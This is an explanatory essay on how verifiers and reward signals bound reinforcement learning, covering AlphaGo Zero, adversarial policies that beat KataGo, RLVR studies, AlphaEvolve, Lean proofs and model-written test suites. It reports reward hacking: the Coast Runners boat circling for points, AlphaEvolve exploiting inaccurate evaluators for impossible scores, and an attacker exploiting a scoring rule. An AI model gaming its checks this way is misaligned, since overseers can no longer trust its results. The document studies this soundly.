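AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After nine hours of training on 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. DeepMind published the full evaluation in 2018, and its announcement described a style of play "unconstrained by the norms of human play". AlphaZero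 still rediscovered the 12 most common human openings, so people had already worked out much that was sound.

Only the training method was general. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Why winning was not a ceiling

The rules of chess define winning completely, so checkmate is a win by definition. As long as the players accept the rules, a game checker can't produce a false positive. Passing a test suite, by contrast, is only evidence that a program does what its user wants.

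The rules also score only the result. Stockfish evaluated positions using carefully tuned weights on features that human grandmasters had designed. That is close to what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, since somebody decided beforehand what a good position looks like. AlphaGo Zero's reward included no such judgement. DeepMind even dropped a rule of thumb that had stopped all earlier Go programs from filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive. Every legal way of winning earned the same +1, including those that no human had thought of.

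A game result is as coarse as a test verdict, though. In Go, a win by half a point gets the same reward as a win by 50. This pass/fail reward stayed informative because AlphaGo Zero trained against opponents close to its own strength. DeepMind gave the longer-trained AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and the version that beat Lee a rating of 3,739. By the Elo formula, a player with that lead loses about one game in 4,100. If AlphaGo Zero had trained only against the older program, it would have won nearly every game and learned almost nothing.

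AlphaGo Zero instead played against the best version of itself so far. Each new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. (AlphaZero played against its latest version.) Every game of Go then had a winner and a loser of about the same strength, so the reward kept distinguishing better play from worse. A small improvement in play led to extra wins, and the opponent soon had the same improvement.

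Perfect play is still an upper limit under this arrangement. Silver, Hubert and colleagues mention that chess experts believe a perfect game ends in a draw. If so, two perfect players would draw every game, and the reward would saturate. But the game itself sets that limit, and the specifier doesn't need to know where it lies.

The rules also let a program work out the consequences of any legal move, so AlphaGo Zero could search at every turn and learn from the search's choice. This gave it a separate training signal for each position, whereas ordinary GRPO gives one reward to a whole rollout. Some of AlphaGo Zero's success may be due to this extra information, and not only to how well the rules define success.

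### Rewards that designers add

A win comes at the end of a long game, and a beginner may rarely win. Designers therefore sometimes add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Each added reward is based on a designer's opinion about what leads to success.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a failure in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. According to DeepMind (2020), the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also got a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under that reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

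Suppose a boat earns 100 points for finishing and 10 for each block, and a small loop contains three blocks that keep reappearing. Each loop then earns 30 points, so four loops earn more than finishing. Training would make the agent better at circling.

DeepMind adds that shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". To build such a reward, the designer gives every situation a number, such as the distance covered along the course, and the agent's reward is the change in that number. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a boat that moves 50 metres forward and then drifts 50 metres back gets no net reward, so it gains nothing by circling. The reward can still speed up learning by showing the agent which direction is forward. The designer's opinion then affects how fast the agent learns but not which behaviour is best.

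A shaping reward could have held AlphaGo Zero back. After three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. A designer with a beginner's understanding might well have added a reward for each captured stone, which would have kept reinforcing the beginner's style even when dropping it would have improved the program's play.

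### Who counts the score in Go

Even a simple win condition can depend on a choice by whoever writes the rule. When two people finish a game of Go, they agree which stones are "dead", meaning their owner could not save them, and remove these before counting. This takes judgement, but a program needs an exact rule. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring because the human scoring systems are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, dead stones that nobody has captured stay on the board and count. DeepMind used Chinese rules for AlphaGo Zero's matches.

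The difference did not visibly harm AlphaGo Zero, as its 100–0 result shows, but it mattered a great deal for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, the attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top European player.

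The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, as a person might when the rest of the game looks settled, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the attacker got points for its corner and KataGo got none for the area where the stray stones stood, so the attacker won. Human players would have removed those stones and given KataGo the win.

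It isn't obvious who deserved to win. KataGo blundered under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which it had trained with, but by human custom the checker scored a lost game as a win.

The attacker is itself an example of what training against a fixed checker can produce. Its reward depended on a scoring rule and an opponent that never changed, so it learned to exploit that opponent and beat it almost every time, but amateur players beat the attacker easily. In ordinary self-play, the opponent would have learned not to pass, and the trick would have stopped working.

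But self-play doesn't find every weakness. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which lured it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, a mistake unrelated to scoring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far above the best humans. Human experts have learned to win with the same plan. Under the rules, KataGo's mistake would have correctly counted against it every time. But even a faultless checker can't teach a model about situations that never come up in training, and KataGo trained against copies of itself, which apparently seldom steered games into such positions.

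### Game rules and test suites

The table compares the rules of a game that a system learns by self-play with a test suite that a developer uses to train a language model.

| | Game rules with self-play | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines success? | The rules, which the players accept as the meaning of winning | The specifier, whose tests stand in for what the user wants |
| Does it accept every valid solution? | Yes, any legal way of winning | Not always, because some tests are overly strict |
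| Is there a top mark? | A win, which gets harder to earn as the opponent improves | A pass, which stays the same however good the program is |
| Does difficulty rise with skill? | Yes, the opponent is the system itself | Only if the developers add harder tasks |
| Where does the learner start? | Random play for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, human games for AlphaGo | A model that has learned from human writing |
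| What does an attempt cost? | For AlphaGo Zero, about 0.4 seconds of search per move | Up to tens of thousands of word fragments, plus running the tests |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, though AlphaZero's chess run was over eight times larger. However, AlphaGo Zero played all of its games on a single task and learned from every position in them, while R1-Zero spread its attempts over many questions and got one score per attempt.

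A test suite can be more like a game. If its tests check only the behaviour the user asked for, it may accept nearly every valid solution. Developers can also add harder tasks as the model improves. The first difference in the table is probably the hardest to remove, since somebody still has to decide what the program should do.

### The starting point as a rival explanation

The row about where the learner starts complicates the whole comparison. If a model trained against a test suite writes only conventional programs, the tests may have rejected all others, or the model may never have written any others.

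With 16 rollouts per question, an approach that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16% chance of appearing in a group. If it appears and every rollout in the group passes, it gets no more reinforcement than the conventional ones. AlphaGo's search could find a move this unlikely by trying thousands of continuations, and if the conventional move was worse, it would lose more often against an opponent as strong as AlphaGo.

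Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR takes language models beyond what their base models can do. They compared each trained model with its base model on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is a rough measure of how many problems the model can solve at all. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

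| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts shrank. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code, in problems with pictures, and with other training algorithms. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed and failed to solve four that the base model had solved.

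They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical solutions, though they tested only two problems. They conclude that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning. Answer keys don't prescribe a method, so the lack of new reasoning is unlikely to come from the specifier's narrow idea of correct reasoning.

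Their test of distillation supports this. In distillation, a model learns by imitating solutions that a stronger model has written. A 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues judged all the models by their final answers, so the checker had room for better results than reinforcement learning had reached. (DeepSeek-R1 had itself trained with RLVR, from a far larger base model, so the experiment can't show where its reasoning originally came from.)

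Yue and colleagues think the contrast with AlphaGo Zero arises because a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves. Reinforcement learning from scratch would almost never produce a correct answer, so training has to start from a model that already writes sensible text. Most attempts that differ greatly from that model's usual outputs are nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already did.

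Pass@k can overstate mathematical ability, however, because a wrong argument can end in the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024, the number that Yue and colleagues used for this contest. They removed the problems that looked guessable, read the reasoning behind solutions to the hardest remaining ones, and still found the same pattern. Guessing is also far less likely to pass a set of programming tests. Scale is a more serious limitation, since their models had at most 32 billion parameters and their own training runs were short. They leave open whether a model trained for longer would overtake the base model, and found that using 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 improved pass@k somewhat.

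*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more hopeful results that other researchers have since reached. Some of those studies scored the whole chain of reasoning and found that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. Another found that longer, carefully controlled training can widen the range of problems a model solves. But the review also cites evidence that GRPO only sharpens existing habits unless rare correct attempts receive enough weight.

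A model learns nothing from GRPO on problems it never solves. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to these, and the smaller model was trained on them before ordinary GRPO began. The researchers repeated this cycle three times.

They tried this on five models with seven or eight billion parameters. Averaged over two AIME contests and a standard set of 500 problems, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while with plain RLVR it was 0.5 points lower. The reward still came from an automatic check of the answer and the algorithm was still GRPO, so the gain came from what the models had seen and which problems they practised on. But the new methods came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that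 reinforcement learning can discover them unaided, and a developer whose model is already the strongest available has no such teacher.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero learned Go under the same rules but from different starting points. Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero, but it began with human games and used some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not limit it to human level. It then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The hand-designed features may explain part of that gap, but the win condition can't, because it was the same for both programs.

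## Checkers that can confirm what their authors could not produce

The rules of Go can be used to judge play far beyond the skill of the people who wrote them, and self-play keeps the games difficult. Many problems in mathematics and computing have no opponent, but they share Go's more important property that recognising a solution takes much less work, or much less insight, than finding one. People can therefore write checkers for problems they couldn't solve.

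### Checking an answer without knowing it

Matrix multiplication shows how large the difference can be. To multiply two matrices (tables of numbers) A and B, each with n rows and n columns, the textbook method computes n² entries, using n multiplications for each. For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications.

Suppose a program returns a matrix C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to test C without recomputing the product. The checker draws a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is correct, the two columns always agree. One trial takes about 3n² multiplications, or three million for n = 1,000.

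For a small example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The true product has a 3 where C has a 5. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (2, 4), so the error goes undetected. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (1, 3) and Cr is (1, 5), which reveals the error. Two of the four possible columns reveal it.

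A wrong C of any size passes a trial with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C, and suppose its entry dᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, isn't zero. Row i of Dr is then dᵢⱼrⱼ plus a sum that doesn't involve rⱼ. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A wrong C passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 trials take 6% as many multiplications as the textbook method.

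The specifier has to know what a matrix product is, but doesn't need a fast way to compute one. If the arithmetic is exact, a correct C always passes, however strange the method that produced it. A wrong C can sometimes pass too, but the checker draws r after the program has returned C, so a model can't learn which wrong matrices will pass. That would change if a developer saved time by choosing 20 columns before training and reusing them. Any matrix that agreed with AB on those 20 columns would then pass every time, so the checker's errors would be systematic instead of random.

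Blum and Kannan (1995) developed the general idea, program checking, in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A program checker examines the program's answer to one particular input and doesn't try to prove the program right for all inputs. A project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, places program checking between the older techniques of proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

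This approach would fix the earlier example of a function that returns the distinct values in a list. The checker can confirm that every value in the input appears exactly once in the output and that the output contains no other values, so it accepts any order instead of requiring a match with the specifier's output. If it also draws new lists for every rollout, a function that has stored the answers for a few known lists will fail. The specifier states how a correct output relates to its input without supplying a correct output.

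Some answers are hard to check on their own, so the program has to supply extra evidence, called a certificate. Suppose the question is whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that no two linked points share a colour. A valid colouring proves that they can, and a closed loop with an odd number of links proves that they can't, because colours have to alternate along a loop. Either certificate is quick to check, even if finding it took a long search. But many questions have a short certificate for only one of the two answers, which limits what open-ended scores can establish.

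### Exact identities

Until 1969 every known method of multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices took eight multiplications. Volker Strassen then found a scheme that takes seven. Two of his seven products are m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, and their sum is

$$a_{11}b_{12}-a_{11}b_{22}+a_{11}b_{22}+a_{12}b_{22}=a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22},$$

which is the top right entry of AB. The other three entries take a few more lines of the same algebra, so a student can confirm in minutes a scheme that mathematicians had missed.

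Strassen's scheme never swaps the order of the a's and b's, so each entry can itself be a matrix. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying the scheme once to the blocks and once within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. A program can check any proposed 4-by-4 scheme by multiplying out its products and comparing 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the values required by the definition of matrix multiplication, 64 of which are one and the rest zero.

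In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which was based on AlphaZero, treated the search as a single-player game. Each move added one multiplication to the scheme, and the aim was to satisfy the identity in as few moves as possible. For 4-by-4 matrices it found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that in 2025 AlphaEvolve found the first scheme of this kind that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers (which include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. Applied repeatedly to large N-by-N matrices, the scheme takes roughly N^2.792 multiplications, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's. For N = 4,096, that is about 12% fewer.

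A numerical search usually ends with decimals that only nearly satisfy the identity. The scheme is proven once someone replaces them with exact values and all 4,096 coefficients match. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) used algebra to convert AlphaEvolve's scheme into one that doesn't need complex numbers. It did the same for a scheme that multiplies a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 matrix with 63 multiplications, where the textbook method takes 84. People could therefore check, simplify and extend the search's output without knowing how the search had reached it.

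AlphaTensor learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that came from the identity, whereas AlphaEvolve does not change its language models. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, asks a model to modify some of the better ones, scores the new versions with an evaluator, and builds on those with the highest scores. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which uses an open-source system of the same design, contrasts this approach with methods that adjust a model's parameters to one problem. AlphaEvolve's results show what a search can find with a checker, but not what a model would learn from training against it.

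### Scores without a top mark

The identity for a matrix product either holds or it doesn't, but many checkers measure a quantity that can be improved. The paper on Zarankiewicz numbers describes a search for tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. A program can check for the pattern exactly and count the ones without anyone knowing the largest possible count. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same idea to software, using an evaluator that compiles and scores each candidate and keeps only correct programs that rank near the top.

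Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report the widest test in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. For most problems, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that searched for a solution, rather than proposing one directly. The program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and started from the best solution so far. Calling a language model is slow and checking a candidate is often fast, so one call could start a search through millions of candidates.

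One of the problems asks how many points one can mark on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found an arrangement of 110 points. They suspected that 112 was possible, because the best arrangements they knew had 28 points on a 16-by-16 grid and 56 on a 32-by-32 grid, but they searched for months without finding such an arrangement. AlphaEvolve found one after a few days. Checking it means comparing distances in 227,920 sets of three points, which a computer does almost instantly.

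The table gives three other records, with proven limits. The limit for the cubes is the side length of a cube with a volume of 11.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 | 868 |
| Points in a 10-by-10-by-10 grid, no five on one sphere or plane (more is better) | 27 | 28 | 40 |
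| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (less is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 | 2.224 |

These scores don't settle the gap between the last two columns. Anyone can confirm that 593 spheres fit by measuring the distances between them. Nobody has found comparable evidence that 594 wouldn't fit, so the checker can confirm a new record but not that it is the best possible.

A pass/fail reward gives a model nothing more to learn from once every attempt passes, but an open-ended score still ranks the attempts. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a constant that can't exceed 1. The best known example gave 0.889, and a quick experiment with AlphaEvolve reached 0.896. Two other researchers then reached 0.902 with a different method. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it found a similar method, refined it and reached 0.961.

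Something other than the checker often limits a search. In another problem, the goal is to find the longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums stay between −2 and 2. Mathematicians know that the longest has 1,160 terms, and the checker would have accepted it. AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before its progress slowed. After the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try, it reached 380 in the same amount of time.

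Expert advice in the prompt nearly always improved the results, and users who knew the subject did much better than those who didn't. This expertise guided the search without restricting what the checker would accept. Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

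In one case, a search contradicted what the people who wrote the checker believed. The problem was to find which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for every polynomial of a given degree. The researchers thought they knew all such pairs. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that break the inequality, scored by how many pairs the polynomials ruled out. They expected it to rule out every pair outside their set, but it could not rule out some of them. For degree five, with one constant at zero, they had believed that the other had to be at least 0.6, but AlphaEvolve could rule out only values below about 0.543. The researchers found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions, and another mathematician later proved the corrected bounds.

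This worked because the score came from the definition of the problem, not from a key that held the researchers' supposed answer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The specifier writes the statement, and a person or a model supplies the proof. Lean breaks the proof down into elementary steps, which its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks. The kernel accepts any proof whose steps are all valid, even if it is ugly, enormously long or unlike anything a mathematician would write. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes about one line to state, but mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742.

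The kernel does reject correct arguments that are incomplete by its standards. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this limit while looking for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points containing a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a Google model called Deep Think wrote a proof of its size, and AlphaProof turned that into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the proof drew on the theory of elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. Even in three dimensions, the proof had to rely on results already in Lean's main library.

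AlphaProof, which DeepMind trained on the kernel's verdicts, is the most direct evidence that training against a proof checker can work. The developer doesn't need to know how to prove a training statement, or even whether it is true, because the model can also earn reward by disproving it. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem setters already had solutions, as in the programming contests.

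OpenAI has recently worked on problems without known solutions. In September 2026, it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that these came from about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro.

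Many of these results have no formal proof yet. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would reject a formal proof that depended on such an error, so the withdrawals are a good reason to trust the results with Lean proofs more than the rest.

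International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in computer science, and that OpenAI hasn't named the model or published its prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Lean can't verify those claims, because its kernel checks a proof without any record of how it was produced. If the formal statements are right, the Lean proofs show that a checker can confirm results that nobody had before. They don't show how much of the model's ability came from training against a checker.

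### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but the specifier must ensure that the statement means what they intended. Small details can change the meaning. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that type has no negative values. A formula copied directly from paper may therefore mean something different in Lean.

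Many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős take only a sentence or two to state, but even these are easy to formalize incorrectly. One asks for the largest set of whole numbers up to N such that ab + 1 is divisible by a square greater than 1 for all a and b in the set, including when a and b are the same number. If the formal version requires a and b to be different, the set {1, 3} qualifies, since 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, although it fails the original condition because 1 × 1 + 1 = 2. The kernel would accept a valid proof about the altered problem, and a model rewarded for that proof would have learned to solve the wrong problem.

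Assumptions can cause the same trouble. If the assumptions in a formal statement contradict one another, anything follows from them, so the proof may be trivial. If they are stronger than intended, the proof covers less than it appears to. According to Mint, OpenAI's 14 revisions dealt with problems in statements and hypotheses as well as in proofs and citations. The best protection is probably for people to read the formal statement closely, which is manageable because it is usually far shorter than the proof. They can also test its definitions on small cases whose answers they know.

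A valid proof of the right statement may still not be a discovery. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an OpenAI manager's claim that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. A Lean proof of each result would have passed the kernel even though none of the results was new.

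### Scores that are too good to be true

Evaluators that calculate with approximate numbers have a more direct weakness, because they give excellent scores to some invalid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), by another group that used AlphaEvolve, explains that this happens because the system optimises whatever the evaluation program measures.

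On the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that scored well on a quantity involving integrals, which are areas under curves. Their evaluator accepted any function and estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up producing a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, so the scores were impossibly high. The researchers say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, a restriction that worked well on similar problems.

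In another case, the calculation was accurate, but Georgiev and colleagues had measured the wrong thing. The problem asks how few triangles a network can contain, given the share of its pairs of points that are linked. They asked for 100 networks, plotted each one's share of links against its share of triangles, joined the points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. The curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations that no network has. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and got a better score than the true curve allows.

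The researchers noticed because another mathematician had already solved the problem, so they could compare the areas. On an unsolved problem, the same score might have looked like a new record. The researchers replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every network, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the true boundary.

A checker can also score every tested case correctly and still mislead about how a method performs on other cases. The goal of a 2025 olympiad problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025-by-2025 grid except for one square in each row and column. The answer is 2,112, while a simple construction takes 4,048. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n-by-n grid but scored it only when n was a perfect square, such as 2025 = 45². Its tilings were optimal for perfect squares but unreliable for other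 sizes. On a different problem, AlphaEvolve's construction seemed to beat a known rate of growth, but further analysis suggested that the advantage came from the tested sizes and would disappear for much larger ones.

Exact checking removes many of these errors, but it can also exclude valid solutions. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals, and could be fooled, with a slower one that used exact fractions. For the touching spheres, they accepted a tiny numerical error and relied on a mathematical argument that an exact arrangement lies close by. On a problem about points and lines, rounding makes it impossible to be sure that a point lies exactly on a line, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact and removed false positives, but it also ruled out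 some valid arrangements.

### Tasks that have no such checker

Most of the tasks above ask for an object with a property that a program can test. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects such tasks into a benchmark, where solving a problem takes discovery and a fixed program checks the answer. Some questions about these objects have no comparable checker. For example, a program can time a piece of code but usually can't tell whether faster code exists.

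For other tasks, checking takes longer than proposing an answer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei says that an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. He adds that anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. A checker could measure something sooner, such as weight after a month, but the specifier would have to decide that this was a good enough substitute. A model could then learn to propose diets that cause quick weight loss but do lasting harm.

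Software belongs partly in this group. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* claims that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see whether photos load, but not whether an attacker could read private messages. Program checking can cover a function with a precisely defined correct output, such as one that sorts a list. It doesn't help when the request is vague, or when the maintainers have to decide whether a change suits their project. Someone could write a formal statement of what the program should do, but for a large system that statement might be nearly as long as the program and just as likely to contain mistakes.

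## Whether the ceiling rises when models write and repair the checkers

The argument for a ceiling depends on the specifier staying less capable than the model in training. But developers now have models write tests, judge answers and look for mistakes in existing checkers, so the specifier may be about as capable as the model it grades. In most of these arrangements, people still supply part of the checker, and that part largely determines the ceiling.

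### How a model writes tests

Programming contests are a convenient place to try this, because the problems and many accepted solutions are public but the organisers' tests mostly aren't. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write tests for 26,600 contest problems, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. They call the result HardTests. The procedure for each problem is:

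1. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem.
2. It writes a program that generates random inputs within the stated limits. If the answer is always one of a few values, such as yes or no, it writes a generator for each value so that the tests cover them all.
3. It describes several flawed solutions, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes generators for those cases.
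4. It writes a validator, a program that discards any input that breaks the problem's rules.
5. Up to eight human-written solutions run on the remaining inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared answers become the expected outputs.

An example from He and colleagues shows why the third step matters. Given a tree of linked points, the task is to find the total length of the paths from every point to the root. A naive program that adds up each path separately is fast enough on a random tree because the paths are short. On a single chain of 100,000 points, it has to add about five billion links and runs out of time. Random generation would almost never produce such a chain.

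In the method of He et al., GPT-4o chooses the test inputs and human-written programs supply the expected outputs. They dropped every problem that had no human solution, and only 68% of the problems they collected had one. The method can make a checker stricter, but it can't produce one for a problem that nobody has solved.

### How often the tests are wrong

He et al. ran the tests on programs whose correctness they knew from official tests or contest websites. The table compares HardTests with two older sets: TACO, whose inputs a model wrote directly, and CodeContests, whose developers altered existing inputs. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels.

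| Tests | Correct programs rejected (7B model's programs) | Accepted programs that were wrong (7B model's programs) | Correct programs rejected (human programs) | Accepted programs that were wrong (human programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 21.0% | 39.0% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| CodeContests | 14.0% | 48.4% | 13.7% | 22.1% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 7.7% | 57.6% | 5.8% | 37.3% |
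| HardTests, complete | 8.3% | 20.8% | 7.0% | 20.9% |

The columns on accepted programs show that inputs GPT-4o wrote directly rejected few correct programs but accepted many wrong ones. The complete set, which adds the generators' inputs, rejected far more wrong programs and almost no additional correct ones. These columns don't give the false positive rate, because they also depend on how many wrong programs the model or the contestants wrote.

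The better tests also helped in training, though the evidence is limited. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests, and evaluated it on 105 others. On the first attempt, the model solved 37.0% after training with TACO and 39.4% after training with HardTests, a difference of fewer than three problems. Within ten attempts, it solved 57.1% and 64.8%, a difference of eight problems.

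Repairing tests that accept wrong programs can make them reject correct ones, as happened with CodeContests. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the dataset, generating extra tests and filtering the problems cut the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%. For *CodeContests+* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues ran 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts on 10,166 of the dataset's problems. On more than 4,000 of those problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions.

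Altering a test input can break the rules of the problem. Suppose a program must order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, and the altered input makes two jobs depend on each other. No valid order exists, so correct programs may crash or print different things, and they fail if the test expects whatever a reference program printed. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests obeyed the problems' rules. The other main cause of correct programs failing was problems with many right answers. Ten independent jobs can be put in 3.6 million orders, but a test that compares against a stored output accepts only one.

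Wang, Liu and colleagues had one model-based agent write input generators and another write validators, which returned error reports until every input obeyed the problem's rules. For each problem with several right answers, a third agent wrote a program to test whether an output was valid instead of comparing it with a stored answer. Blum and Kannan described this kind of checker, and it raises the ceiling because it accepts valid answers that nobody listed.

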